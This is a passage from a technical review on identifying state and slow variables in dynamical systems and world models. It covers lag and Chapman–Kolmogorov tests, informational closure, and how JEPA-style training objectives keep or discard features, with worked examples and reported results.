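Knowing the dimension doesn't identify the variables. When Chen and colleagues shrank the first network's latent directly to the estimated dimension, training failed. They instead trained a second autoencoder to compress the existing latents to that number of variables, which they call neural state variables.

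For the single pendulum, a small network recovered the arm's angle from the two neural state variables with an error of about 6 degrees, compared with about 20 degrees from the first two principal components of the 8,192-number latent. For the rigid double pendulum, the errors in the two angles were about 10 degrees.

The compression also made long rollouts more stable. Models that passed predictions through a large latent soon produced blurred or empty frames for the double pendulums, because small errors pushed the latent away from values that correspond to possible states. A latent with only as many variables as the system needs has no extra directions in which to drift. Compression made single-step predictions less accurate, however, so Chen and colleagues got the best results by using the large latent for a few steps and then passing one step through the small one. They also warn against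 judging rollouts by pixel error, which can be lower for an empty background than for a clear picture of a slightly misplaced pendulum.

The original neural state variables are hard to interpret because they can jump between neighbouring frames. The second autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct its input, not to keep successive states close together. Huang, Cho and Chen (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, added a penalty for large steps between successive states. A second penalty prevents the states from collapsing by spreading them through the available space.

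Smooth variables made it possible to fit a differential equation and analyse it. The analysis located the pendulum's resting position and estimated its natural frequency as 5.16 radians per second, compared with a true value of 5.43. For a mass on a spring, the estimate was 10.6 and the true value 8.94, so the equations are useful for exploring a system but not yet for precise measurement. The approach assumes continuous motion, and extending it to collisions remains future work.

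TIDE goes further by penalising rapid changes in the first four time differences of each variable and training a predictor at the same time. For the single pendulum, its variables shared 0.68 units of information with the angle and angular velocity, against 0.48 for the original neural state variables. The gain for the double pendulum was small, from 1.35 to 1.39. Zhang and colleagues also wrote TIDE's variables as formulas in the familiar quantities. The formulas fit well, but the one for the first pendulum variable combines several sines of the angle, so a person would still find the angle easier to use.

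In *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations*, Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) returned to the pendulum videos with a bottleneck that compresses both the past and the future. Predictive information stopped rising at two latent variables and two frames. This is correct, since one frame shows the angle but not the velocity. The two variables formed a smooth map of angle and angular velocity without any smoothness penalty on the encoder, although the predictor modeled each step as an adjustment to the current latent.

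The predictor used in training made poor long forecasts, but a separate model fitted afterwards to the same variables did better. This fits the idea that variables and dynamics can be chosen separately. Martini and colleagues caution that the method might also keep static or slowly changing nuisances, such as a scratch on a camera lens.

### State variables and slow variables are different counts

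The intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to specify the present state. The number of slow variables can be smaller, because it counts only those that still matter for prediction after most of the information in that state has been lost. In the running example, the state has two dimensions for every value of e, but only one variable is slow when e = 0.01.

Estimates from data can differ from both counts because they depend on which states the recording contains. Without noise, the running example with e = 0.01 soon settles onto the line y = 0.5025x, and the neighbour-counting method would give a dimension of 1. If random kicks scatter the points across the plane, the method would give 2, although there is still only one slow variable. For the fire, an estimate of 8 or 10 describes only the variation visible in a small video, and the state of the burning gas has far more dimensions.

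Predicting the next swing of a frictionless double pendulum requires two angles and two angular velocities. If the pendulum is swinging chaotically, small errors in these four numbers soon ruin the forecast, but its energy stays constant. After a thousand swings, energy is the only one of these five quantities that a forecaster can still predict, and it limits how high the arms can reach.

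## Testing whether a chosen set of variables is complete

Each method so far produces a list of variables that may be incomplete. Three tests can reveal a missing variable. If the list is complete, implied timescales should stop rising as the lag time grows, long forecasts chained from short steps should match the recording, and adding the full state should not improve the forecast.

A system with three states shows how the tests work. At each step it moves with these probabilities:

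| | to A | to B1 | to B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| from B1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| from B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |

An observer sees whether the system is in A or B, but can't tell B1 from B2. The difference matters because a visit to B1 lasts 2 steps on average and a visit to B2 lasts 20. In the long run, the system spends 31 per cent of its time in A, 6 per cent in B1 and 63 per cent in B2. An observer who counts transitions in a long recording therefore finds that A follows A with probability 0.8 and A follows B with probability 0.09. These two probabilities make up the observer's one-step model.

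### The lag test

A two-state model has one eigenvalue besides 1, which is the chance of staying in A minus the chance of moving from B to A. Here it is 0.71, so the implied timescale is 2.9 steps. The observer can repeat the count at longer lags:

| Lag (steps) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied timescale (steps) | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 6.9 |

The full matrix gives a true timescale of 7.25 steps. The observer's estimate starts too low because the sequence of As and Bs mixes two processes. Its autocorrelation after n steps is

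0.67 × 0.871^n + 0.33 × 0.379^n.

The second term soon vanishes, but the factor of 0.67 in the first keeps lowering the estimate. *Markov models* (Prinz et al., 2011) shows that for reversible systems the resulting error in the slowest decay rate shrinks at least as fast as 1/lag, but that can be too slow to be useful. In this example, the estimate comes within 10 per cent of the true value only at a lag of 27 steps. At that lag the autocorrelation is 0.016, and it takes about 4,000 independent pairs of observations just to reduce the sampling error to 0.016.

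Choosing a better variable works much faster than lengthening the lag. The slow eigenfunction of the full matrix is 1 in A, 1.35 in B1 and −0.63 in B2, so it separates B2 from the other states. Tracking only whether the system is in B2 gives a timescale of 7.0 steps at a lag of one.

### The Chapman–Kolmogorov test

If the chosen variables are Markovian, applying the model for one lag n times should give the same result as a model estimated directly at n lags:

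T(n × lag) = T(lag)^n,

where T is the matrix of transition probabilities. This is the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation. For the observer's model, the chance of being in A some steps after starting there is:

| Steps after A | 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step model, chained | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Truth | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

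The model's estimate is too low because it doesn't distinguish B1 from B2. A system in B is usually in B2, but one that has just left A is equally likely to be in B1 or B2, and from B1 it soon returns to A.

In the table, the model matches the data at one step by construction, and both rows have reached the long-run average after 50 steps, so the test is informative only between those times. Prinz and colleagues therefore advise comparing the model with the data at every available time between the lag and the slowest relaxation time. They start from one group of states, compute the chance of being in that group later from both the model and the data, and check whether the difference exceeds the statistical error. For continuous variables, *Identification of kinetic order parameters for non-equilibrium dynamics* (2018) compares predicted and measured covariances instead. In *VAMPnets*, Mardt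 and colleagues train a neural encoder at one lag, then keep it fixed while they recompute the matrices at other lags.

A model can pass the lag test and still fail this one. *Markov State Models Reveal a Two-Step Mechanism of miRNA Loading* describes simulations of Argonaute, a protein that binds small RNA molecules. A 480-state model had timescales that levelled off at a lag of about 20 nanoseconds, and it correctly predicted how long the protein stayed in each state. The researchers then merged the 480 states into seven. The timescale plot still agreed with that of the larger model, but the seven-state model relaxed faster than the simulations. Prinz and colleagues explain that a plateau in the timescales is not enough because Markovian dynamics require the eigenvectors, as well as the timescales, to stay the same at every lag.

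### Informational closure

The most direct test is whether someone who knew the full state X could forecast the chosen variables Z any better. If not,

I(Z_future; X_now | Z_now) = 0,

where the vertical bar means "given that Z_now is already known". In the example, the present letter gives 0.37 bits about the next one, and the full state adds 0.06. Ten steps ahead, the letter gives 0.020 bits and the full state adds 0.010. The hidden difference therefore contributes a larger share to the longer forecast, even though the total is smaller. After ten steps, the chance of being in A is 0.47 from B1 and 0.24 from B2.

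*Software in the natural world* works out the condition for a three-state system. Merging two of the states gives a closed description when both have the same chance of moving to the third. Here those chances are 0.5 and 0.05, so the merged description is not closed.

The same paper gives a four-state system that, like the moving tape of random digits, is Markovian to its observer but not closed. From state 1 or 3 the system moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from 2 or 4 it moves to 3 or 4, again with equal probability. An observer sees A for states 1 and 2, and B for states 3 and 4. The letters look like tosses of a fair coin, so they pass the lag test and the Chapman–Kolmogorov test. Yet the full state gives one bit of information about the next letter, which it determines exactly, but none about the letters after that. A forecaster interested only in longer horizons can therefore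 ignore the full state.

The paper's own definition of informational closure differs slightly because it conditions on the whole past of Z, which can partly replace a missing variable. When the three-state system has just entered B, its chance of returning to A at the next step is 0.275. If it stays in B for five more steps, the chance falls to 0.07, because by then it is probably in B2. The description is still not closed, since the chance given the full state is exactly 0.5 or 0.05.

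Two related properties concern causal states. A causal state is a group of past histories that all lead to the same forecast.

- **Causal closure.** Group the histories of the full system by what they imply for the future of Z, then group the histories of Z in the same way. Z is causally closed if the two sets of groups match one to one. *Software in the natural world* proves that this is equivalent to informational closure.
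- **Computational closure.** Z is computationally closed if merging the full system's own causal states gives the causal states of Z. When Z depends only on the present state, informational closure implies this property, but the reverse is false. The fair-coin system is computationally closed, because a coin has a single causal state.

The three-state system is not even computationally closed. The observer needs infinitely many causal states, one for A and one for each possible length of stay in B, and merging the full system's three causal states cannot produce them.

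Some useful variables pass the test exactly. Suppose a box with two chambers holds 40 molecules, and at each step a randomly chosen molecule changes chambers with probability one half. The number in the left chamber is closed, because the probabilities for its next value depend only on how many molecules are there, not on which ones. Its decay time is 39.5 steps. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, applies the same idea to whole sciences, treating a level of description as well defined if it has closure.

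But a closed variable isn't necessarily useful, since constants and pure noise are also closed. Anyone forecasting a quantity Y should also check that I(Y_future; X_now | Z_now) is zero or negligible.

Estimating these quantities directly is hard in large systems. A practical substitute is to train one forecaster on Z and another on Z plus extra variables, then compare their errors on withheld data. If the predicted quantity is Gaussian, cutting the mean square error by 29 per cent corresponds to 0.25 bits of additional information. This comparison can show that Z is incomplete but can't prove it complete, because a missing variable may not have been recorded.

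### Drift, noise and short records

A test can fail even when no state variable is missing. *Temporal and spatial couplings in the dynamics of human walking and running* (Ankaralı, 2026) compared forecasters in this way on seven datasets covering 71 people. The variables were the joint angles and their rates of change at each heel strike. Adding the values from two steps back reduced the forecast error in every dataset, by 3.3 to 29 per cent, as it would if a variable were missing. Most of this apparent memory vanished once the model allowed for measurement noise and let the person's average gait drift slowly. More of it remained in running than in walking in the same people, so a variable may still be missing for running.

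Noise and drift affect the lag test differently. If a variable has a decay time of 9.5 steps and measurement noise makes up half its recorded variance, its implied timescale rises from 1.3 steps at a lag of 1 to 5.7 at a lag of 10, much as in the three-state example. A model that separates the true value from the measurement error corrects this.

Drift produces an implied timescale that grows in proportion to the lag. Suppose a recording is pure noise plus a trend that rises by two standard deviations of the noise from beginning to end. The trend accounts for a quarter of the variance, so the autocorrelation is about 0.25 at every lag much shorter than the recording. The implied timescale is then 0.7 steps at a lag of 1 and 72 at a lag of 100, although the system has no dynamics.

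Drifting variables can also appear connected. *Structural coarse-graining enables noise-robust functional connectivity and reveals hidden inter-subject variability* (2026) shows that independent random walks produce spurious correlations. This makes random walks a useful control. A forecaster can run the same analysis on them and distrust any slow mode that looks no different. *Collective variable discovery in the age of machine learning* (2021) discusses Schultze and Grubmüller's use of this comparison for proteins. If the data do not separate into distinct groups along the slow components, this suggests that the features are poor or the simulation is too short.

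Other remedies are to remove the trend or check that each half of the recording gives the same slow variables. If the system itself is changing, the forecaster may have to restrict the analysis. *Exploring glassy dynamics with Markov state models from graph dynamical neural networks* (2021) does this for a glass that has not reached equilibrium by taking timescales from a period when the glass ages least.

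### Rare transitions absent from the data

Suppose the three-state system also has a state C, which it enters from A with probability 0.0001 per step. A recording of 1,000 steps has a 97 per cent chance of missing C, and every test would then give the same result as if C did not exist. If an event never occurs in a recording of length T, its rate could still be as high as about 3/T at 95 per cent confidence.

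A recording may be too short if a timescale is comparable to its length, or if separate recordings give different averages. The remedy is to start many short runs in places that an ordinary run seldom visits. For Trp-cage, which folded only a few times in the long simulation, Weare and Dinner describe a second dataset of 30-nanosecond runs. Strahan and colleagues spread the starting points evenly over selected pairs of variables and added runs where a separate sampling method showed too few unfolded shapes. The resulting free energies agreed well with those from that method, although the runs totalled only 30 microseconds, about a seventh of the long simulation.

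### A lag that is too short or too long

If the lag is too short, motion within a state does not have time to die out. Prinz and colleagues simulated a particle that occasionally crosses a barrier between two wells. With two states divided at the top of the barrier, they needed a lag of about 2,000 steps to get within 3 per cent of the true timescale. When they moved the dividing line off the top, the process relaxed before the estimate became that accurate. Using six states, with most of the dividing lines close to the barrier, cut the required lag to about 500 steps.

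A forecaster who only needs to know which variables to track can sometimes use a lag that is too short for estimating rates. For alanine dipeptide, a small molecule often used to test such methods, *Measuring and Decomposing Mode Separation via the Canonical Diffusion* (2026) reports that the two longest timescales were still rising at a lag of 10 picoseconds. However, the same two angles were the slowest, in the same order, at every lag from 1 to 10 picoseconds.

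If the lag is too long, the system may change and change back between the two observations. Weare and Dinner describe this problem in one method of learning the committor, the chance of reaching the end state before the start state. As the lag grows, the estimated committor becomes nearly constant across the transition region, and the estimated rate falls in proportion to 1/lag. Stopping each trajectory as soon as it reaches either state fixes both errors.

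A long lag can also make fast variables look slow. A signal that changes sign at every frame looks constant if you only compare frames two apart. *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?* (2024) gives examples of fast cosine waves that have exactly the same correlation at a lag of two frames as their slow counterparts. Also checking the correlation at a lag of one frame distinguishes the fast waves from the slow ones.

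### Slow variables that affect nothing of interest

A weather station's battery voltage may change very slowly and predict its own future almost perfectly, yet have no bearing on tomorrow's rain. Neither the lag test nor closure reveals this, because both concern only how well the variables predict their own future.

The remedy is to remove the variable and see whether forecasts of the target get worse at the chosen horizon. In Ankaralı's comparison, adding sideways motion to two steps of forward motion reduced the error in forecasting forward motion by only 0.4 to 2.4 per cent. Ankaralı concludes that models of healthy gait can treat the two separately. If an irrelevant slow mode hides the one of interest, a modeller can subtract it from the data and search again. This method, called deflation, is the subject of *Deflation reveals dynamical structure in nondominant reaction coordinates*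 (2019).

### Fast triggers with lasting effects

Someone presses a light switch for a moment, and the room stays bright for hours. If each step has a 1% chance of a press, independent of the other steps, the presses have no autocorrelation, and a search for slow variables will discard them. The light has an autocorrelation of 0.98 from one step to the next and a decay time of 49.5 steps. A model that tracks the light but ignores a press in progress will be wrong from the next step onwards. Its rollout will be accurate up to some brief event and then stay wrong in the same direction.

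Usually the forecaster should track the trigger's lasting result and update it when the trigger occurs. If the result is not visible, a label can record that the trigger happened. For molecular reactions, Weare and Dinner describe labels that record whether a trajectory has passed through an intermediate. The observations must also be frequent enough to catch the trigger.

### Actions that change which variables are slow

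Suppose an operator can raise the chance of leaving B2 from 0.05 to 0.5. While the operator does this, B1 and B2 have the same chance of moving to A, so the A/B description is closed. Its implied timescale is 0.83 steps at every lag. A forecaster with recordings from this period would correctly find that tracking A and B is enough. Once the operator stops, the difference between B1 and B2 becomes slow again, and the forecasts fail.

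Actions can also invalidate a model without changing the system's rules. If someone places the fair-coin system in state 1, the next letter is certain to be A, but the observer's model still gives A a probability of one half. *Software in the natural world* explains that computational closure can depend on the system being in its steady state, whereas informational closure does not. It adds that if X leaves out part of the system, closure gives only a best guess about the effects of interventions.

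A forecaster who expects to act, or to advise someone who will, should therefore collect data under varied actions and repeat the tests for each action. The condition becomes I(Z_future; X_now | Z_now, actions) = 0. If the difference between B1 and B2 matters under any action someone might take, it belongs on the list, even if it made no difference in the recordings.

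## Which variables a world model's training objective favours

A world model's latent comes to hold whatever lowers the training loss, so a slow variable may be missing simply because keeping it did little to lower that loss. A forecaster who notices that a list of variables is missing one can add it, but nobody writes such a list for a world model.

### The JEPA loss and collapse

In the notation introduced earlier, with the transition rule h now called the predictor, JEPA training minimises

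average of ‖h(z(t), a(t)) − z(t+1)‖² + λR(z).

Because the first term compares latents rather than pixels, the encoder can leave out any detail of the image. It could even collapse to a constant output, the same risk described earlier for VAMPnets. There are two common remedies.

Stop-gradient treats z(t+1) as a fixed target during each update, so the encoder can lower the loss only by making better predictions. The other remedy is the term R, a penalty on the distribution of latents. VICReg penalises latent coordinates that vary too little or are correlated with each other. SIGReg pushes the whole distribution towards a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction.

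Both remedies rule out a constant latent, but neither specifies what the latent should contain. In the simplest case, the latent z is a single number with variance 1, the maps are linear and there is no stop-gradient. If ρ is the autocorrelation of z over one step, the best predictor is ρz, and its mean square error is 1 − ρ². The loss is therefore lowest for the function with the largest autocorrelation in absolute value. In the reversible version of the running example, with e = 0.01 and a step of 0.1, the slow coordinate gives a loss of 0.095 and y gives 0.77. *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that, with several uncorrelated latents, minimising the loss maximises the VAMP-2 score with the same encoder at both time steps. A linear JEPA is thus close to the methods that chemists use to find slow variables and, like them, favours slow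 variables even when they are not needed.

### The background, the ball and the cue

The claim that JEPAs favour slow features goes back to *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, in which Sobal and colleagues describe an encoder that copies background noise. This noise stays fixed within each video but differs between videos. The prediction error is zero because the noise doesn't change within a video. VICReg's variance requirement holds because the videos differ, and its covariance penalty is zero because the noise values are independent. The encoder therefore reaches the lowest possible loss without representing anything that moves.

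To see whether training finds this solution, they made videos of a dot moving over a distracting background and used a linear probe to recover the dot's position. The JEPAs located the dot well when the background changed at every frame but failed when it stayed fixed, even with a million training videos and separate tuning for each noise level. Adding a second dot that never moved caused a similar drop in performance.

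Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MotionJEPA*, found the same bias in a simulated game of Pong. They trained several encoders and then used nonlinear probes to look for the ball, the two bats and the score. An error of 1 means that the probe did no better than guessing the average:

| Encoder | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random weights | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| LeWorldModel (SIGReg), default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
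| LeWorldModel, tuned | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Inverse dynamics | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

Training with default settings removed information about the ball that the random network had preserved. Tuning restored much of it, but the error for the ball was 0.471 after a five-step rollout. Inverse dynamics trains the encoder so that the action taken between two successive latents can be predicted from them. It kept information about the bats that the actions control and lost everything else.

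The latent had 192 dimensions and the game has only six variables, not counting velocities, so a shortage of dimensions doesn't obviously explain the loss. A likely explanation is that SIGReg pushes the latent to vary in all 192 directions, and nonlinear functions of the score can supply that variation. Each of these functions changes as slowly as the score. In the analysis of time series, one slow variable similarly produced several eigenvalues near 1.

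In another of the games, a side-scroller with a jumping dinosaur, the probe's error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 training steps but was back at 1.0 by 20,000, and nothing in the training loss indicated a problem.

MotionJEPA adds a second encoder, which receives only the difference between two successive frames. A small network must predict that encoder's output from the ordinary latents of the two frames, so those latents have to contain whatever changed. Karmann and colleagues also tested planning on four control tasks after replacing the plain backgrounds with a wood texture that stayed fixed within each run. For goals 25 steps away, LeWorldModel succeeded 20 per cent of the time, inverse dynamics 77 per cent, MotionJEPA 82 per cent, and inverse dynamics combined with MotionJEPA 86 per cent.

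The latent can also lose the opposite kind of variable, one that changes at random. In *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, Pendharkar (2026) used images of 12 × 12 pixels with a predictably moving background and a corner patch that is randomly set to light or dark at every step. The agent earns a reward when its action matches the patch. A linear probe read the patch from a JEPA's latent with 51 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for guessing. Enlarging the latent from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised this only to 56 per cent.

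Also training the latent to predict the reward raised accuracy to 100 per cent. Labelling 5 per cent of the steps with their rewards was enough to reach this, while labelling 2 per cent gave 77 per cent accuracy. The reward-trained latent also dropped patches that did not affect the reward, whereas an encoder trained to reconstruct the image kept every patch.

The patch is not a slow variable, and ignoring it does not worsen forecasts beyond the next step, but an agent that has to act on the patch loses the information it needs. Unpredictability can't fully explain why the JEPAs dropped the patch, because they also dropped one that the agent's own actions switched, even when the predictor received those actions and could in principle have forecast it. The moving background apparently contained enough predictable detail to fill the latent.

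### Predictive closure

In these accounts, whether the objective favours a feature depends on how that feature itself behaves. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg argue in *Predictive Closure* that the JEPA loss depends on which features are in the latent together. For example, a traffic light may be impossible to predict, but its present colour helps predict whether a waiting cyclist will ride off. If the latent contains the cyclist but not the light, the model predicts the cyclist less accurately.

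Their argument starts from the regulariser, which fixes the distribution of latents and therefore its entropy, the number of bits the latent can hold. Call a set of features S feasible if an encoder can represent it and its joint values Y have exactly that entropy. An ideally trained encoder then represents the feasible set that maximises

I(Y_t; Y_(t+1)),

the information that the set's present values give about its own next values.

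The proof starts from the fact that the information between successive latents equals the entropy of the next latent, which is fixed, minus the uncertainty left once the present latent is known. Suppose the prediction errors are Gaussian with the same variance s in each of k dimensions. The squared error is then ks, and the remaining uncertainty is (k/2) log(2πes) plus a constant. Both rise with s, so the encoder that minimises the error also maximises the information. If the errors aren't Gaussian, minimising the loss maximises only a lower bound on the information.

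Since the total entropy is fixed, maximising the information is the same as minimising the sum of two terms, where X is the full observation:

H(Y_(t+1) | X_t) + I(X_t; Y_(t+1) | Y_t).

The first is aleatoric uncertainty, or how unpredictable the set's next values are even to someone who sees everything. The second is predictive leakage, or how much better the full observation predicts those values than the set alone does. The test of informational closure requires leakage to be zero, and here leakage is measured relative to what the model can observe.

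A training objective can favour a set of features even when it would favour none of them individually. For example, suppose a latent has room for two of four one-bit features. A new coin toss sets the light's colour at every step, and the cyclist's next state copies the light's current colour. The other two features, D and E, are unrelated, and each keeps its value with probability 0.85.

| Set | Information about its own future | Aleatoric uncertainty | Predictive leakage |
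|---|---|---|---|
| Light and cyclist | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| D and E | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0 |
| Cyclist and D | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Light and D | 0.39 | 1.61 | 0 |

Taken alone, the light and the cyclist each give no information about their next value, while D and E each give 0.39 bits. Ranking features individually would therefore keep D and E, the two slow ones, but the loss favours the light and the cyclist. If D and E kept their values with probability 0.9, their total would rise to 1.06 bits and the loss would favour them instead, even though the light and the cyclist had not changed.

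When features evolve independently and take up equal room, the two views agree, and ranking the features is enough. The earlier results fit this case. A fixed background adds nothing to either term. Pendharkar's patch adds a full bit of aleatoric uncertainty and removes no leakage, because nothing else in the image depends on it.

Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg tested three predictions on collages of small photographs. They limited the latent to three numbers so that features had to compete.

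In the first test, two photographs sat beside a light that was red or green at random. At every step one photograph changed, and the light correctly indicated which one with probability (1 + q)/2. As q rose from 0 to 1, the light became more useful but no more predictable, and probes decoded it from the latent more accurately. By the formula for mutual information, the light removes 0.19 bits of leakage at q = 0.5 and 1 bit at q = 1, provided the latent encodes which photograph changed.

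The second test used two pairs of photographs, with copying from one position to the other within each pair. Strengthening one copying link in one pair from 0.6 to 1 improved that pair's representation and weakened the other pair's, even though the other pair's links stayed the same.

The third kept one pair fixed and enlarged the competing group from 2 to 16 photographs, holding the average strength of the group's links constant. The latent represented the group less well as it grew. At 16 photographs, it represented the fixed pair better than the group in all three training runs. Enlarging the group also changed the size and layout of its photographs, so capacity may not be the only cause.

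The theory also implies that a designer can influence one variable through another. When the researchers added a loss for reconstructing one photograph, its partner also became easier to read and the other pair became harder to read, though they did only one training run per setting. When they instead gave the photograph directly to the predictor, the partner usually became easier to read, but the two photographs in the competing pair changed in opposite directions, which the theory does not explain. The experiments support the direction of the effects in tiny models, but the size of the effects in a model trained on natural video is unknown.

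### When slow objects disappear

Ren and colleagues found that JEPAs often fail to represent a block lying on a table, even though they should represent it if they favour slow features. They also found that whether a JEPA represents the block depends on the method used to prevent collapse.

Consider a linear encoder with the best possible predictor. Without stop-gradient, the remaining loss is

variance of the next latent − variance that the present latent predicts.

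The encoder can reduce this difference by shrinking or dropping whatever it can't predict. This removes noise and tends to produce latents that move smoothly when the world does. With stop-gradient, the first term is fixed during an update, so the update doesn't push the encoder to remove unpredictable directions or straighten crooked paths. On short recordings, the encoder may even fit chance correlations in the noise while the latent's variance looks normal, and only a probe on new data reveals the problem.

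To study the case without stop-gradient, Ren and colleagues introduced a deliberately weak regulariser, sliced variance regularisation or SVReg. It projects the latents onto random directions u and penalises a direction only if the spread along it is below 1:

average over u of max(0, 1 − standard deviation of z·u)².

The smoothness score comes from encoding a smooth route through a maze and dividing the length of the latent path by its length after a short moving average. A score of 1 means the latent path is smooth. The content score is how much of the variance in an object's position and angle a linear probe explains on new episodes. A negative score means the probe predicts worse than guessing the average. In the PushT task, where an agent has to push a block into place, content was measured while the block was at rest.

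| Training method | Jaggedness, maze | Resting block, variance explained | Success: maze, from above | Success: maze, first person | Success: lifting a cube | Success: PushT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient | 4.48 | 0.20 | 72% | 21% | 80% | 44% |
| Stop-gradient and SVReg | 3.96 | 0.72 | 63% | 46% | 77% | 77% |
| SIGReg | 1.65 | −0.92 | 78% | 43% | 87% | 60% |
| SVReg | 1.07 | −0.27 | 81% | 75% | 77% | 75% |
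| Slow SVReg | 1.02 | 0.79 | 85% | 93% | 89% | 87% |

The maze columns refer to the larger of two mazes and to distant goals. The planner searches for actions that bring the predicted latent close to the latent of a goal image, so the distance between the two needs to shrink as the agent gets nearer to the goal. That distance is misleading when the latent follows a jagged path, and if the latent leaves out the block, the distance can't show whether the block has reached its place.

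The table supports the tradeoff, but it does not show that stop-gradient always preserves content. Plain stop-gradient explained only 20 per cent of the variance in the resting block's pose, though it did much better with SVReg added.

### Two meanings of slow

A background that never changes and a block that usually lies still are both slow, but they differ in how predictable they are. Ren and colleagues split a variable's variance into three shares. Persistence accounts for φ², where φ is the fraction of the variable's value that carries over to the next step. The action accounts for a second share, and δ is the share that neither explains.

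They then ask what happens when a latent coordinate already holds variable i and a trace of variable j appears in it. To first order, the trace grows if the following quantity is positive:

without stop-gradient: δ_i − δ_j − (φ_i − φ_j)²

with stop-gradient: φ_i(φ_j − φ_i)

Suppose a block has φ = 0.95 and moves only when something touches it, so the action explains none of its motion directly and δ is about 0.10. Suppose also that a robot arm has φ = 0.8, and the action explains all but 0.02 of the rest. Without stop-gradient, the arm can displace the block (+0.055), but the block can't displace the arm (−0.10). With stop-gradient, only persistence counts, so both signs reverse and the block can displace the arm.

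So the training loss without stop-gradient favours variables that are predictable given the action. A variable can be predictable because it is slow or because the motors control it. If the predictor did not receive the actions, δ for the arm would be 0.36 and the slower block would be favoured again. A fixed background has φ close to 1 and δ close to 0, so nothing can displace it under either rule. Pendharkar's patch, with φ = 0, is displaced under either rule, and his JEPAs used a form of stop-gradient. Predictive closure also puts the block at risk, because the arm's motion depends little on where the block lies, and the block therefore does little to help predict the rest of the latent.

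The order in which variables enter the latent also matters. Without stop-gradient, the quantity for i displacing j and the one for j displacing i add up to −2(φ_i − φ_j)², so both can be negative, in which case whichever variable fills the coordinate first keeps it. Something similar happened in the cube task, where SVReg lost the cube's height in three of six runs, the three whose random initial encoders revealed the least about height. In runs that began with stop-gradient and switched to SVReg after 20,000 steps, the latent kept the height. The formulas assume a linear model with one shared coordinate, but they fit this pattern better than a theory in which training always finds the best set of variables.

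### Making slow variables cheaper to keep

Slow SVReg, the last row of the table, changes SVReg in two ways. It reserves an eighth of the latent, b, for slow variables and adds the penalty

average of ‖b(t+1) − b(t)‖² / (2 × total variance of b).

This is slow feature analysis applied to part of the latent. Dividing by the variance prevents the encoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking b.

The second change is a gated residual predictor,

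predicted z(t+1) = z(t) + c × f(recent latents, a(t)),

where c is a learned gate for each coordinate that starts at 0.1. The predictor copies the present latent unless it learns otherwise, so an object at rest costs almost nothing to predict.

The slow channels helped more on the cube task, and the gate helped more on PushT. On the cube task, SVReg succeeded 77 per cent of the time alone, 85 per cent with the slow channels, 79 per cent with the gate and 89 per cent with both. On PushT, the explained variance for the resting block was 0.12 with the slow channels alone, 0.59 with the gate alone and 0.79 with both. Under stop-gradient, adding the gate reduced success on the cube task from 80 to 51 per cent, because copying then becomes an easy way to satisfy the loss without learning anything.

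Because of this bias, the default gate lost the fastest rotations in a test with a rotating signal. Starting the gate at 1 recovered most of them. As an alternative to Slow SVReg, Ren and colleagues froze an encoder trained with stop-gradient and trained an SVReg layer on top of it. This reached 87 per cent on both object tasks, close to Slow SVReg, but only 76 per cent on distant goals in the smaller maze, where Slow SVReg reached 99 per cent.

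### Reconstruction and built-in time scales

Training a decoder to reconstruct the observation avoids much of this competition, because every visible feature affects the loss. In the moving-dot experiments, reconstruction found the dot on fixed backgrounds unless the background was much brighter than the dot. But reconstruction weights features by how much they change the picture, so a large irrelevant object may count for much more than a small important one.

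Some designers combine reconstruction with a transition rule with built-in time scales. *Koopman Dreamer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) modifies DreamerV3, an agent that learns by practising inside its own world model. It splits the deterministic part of the latent into pairs of numbers. At each step the model rotates each pair by a learned angle, multiplies it by a learned radius ρ, and adds the effects of the action and a random component. Without those additions, a pair would decay with a time constant of −1/ln ρ steps, which is the implied timescale at a lag of one step.

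The designer sets the range of ρ. In the main control experiments, ρ ranged from 0.85 to 0.95, which corresponds to decay times of 6 to 20 steps. The modified agent beat DreamerV3's published scores on eight of nine tasks. In a simulated forest, with a slightly wider range of ρ, it flew a drone to its target in 74 per cent of 240 attempts, compared with 54 per cent for DreamerV3.

Li and colleagues also varied the upper limit on ρ. Of the six settings, the one with a largest learned radius of 0.849 gave the smallest latent error after 64 steps, but it wasn't the best for any decoded quantity. Strong decay makes latents agree partly by erasing the differences between them. Velocity and obstacle distances were predicted best at 0.881, a decay time of 8 steps, and reward and target position at 0.943, or 17 steps. At 1.026, errors grew with each step, and the latent error was more than 40 times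 larger than at 0.943. The best radius therefore depends on what is being forecast, as does the choice of slow variables. With a low limit, the pairs can't hold the value of a very slow variable for hundreds of steps unless the other terms keep renewing it.

Fujii and Murata (2025), in *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference*, separate the time scales more explicitly. Their world model for a robot arm has a fast and a slow layer of recurrent units, and the slow layer changes more gradually because it has a larger time constant. The model is trained to reconstruct the camera image from both layers together and also from the slow layer alone, which discourages the slow layer from carrying no useful information. Another network predicts only the slow layer's state at the end of a whole action sequence, so the robot can compare plans without simulating every step.

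A unit's time constant sets how fast it can change, but not what it represents. The slow layer may hold the position of a pot lid, the lighting in the room or a smoothed copy of the arm's motion.

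## Which physical quantities trained world models hold

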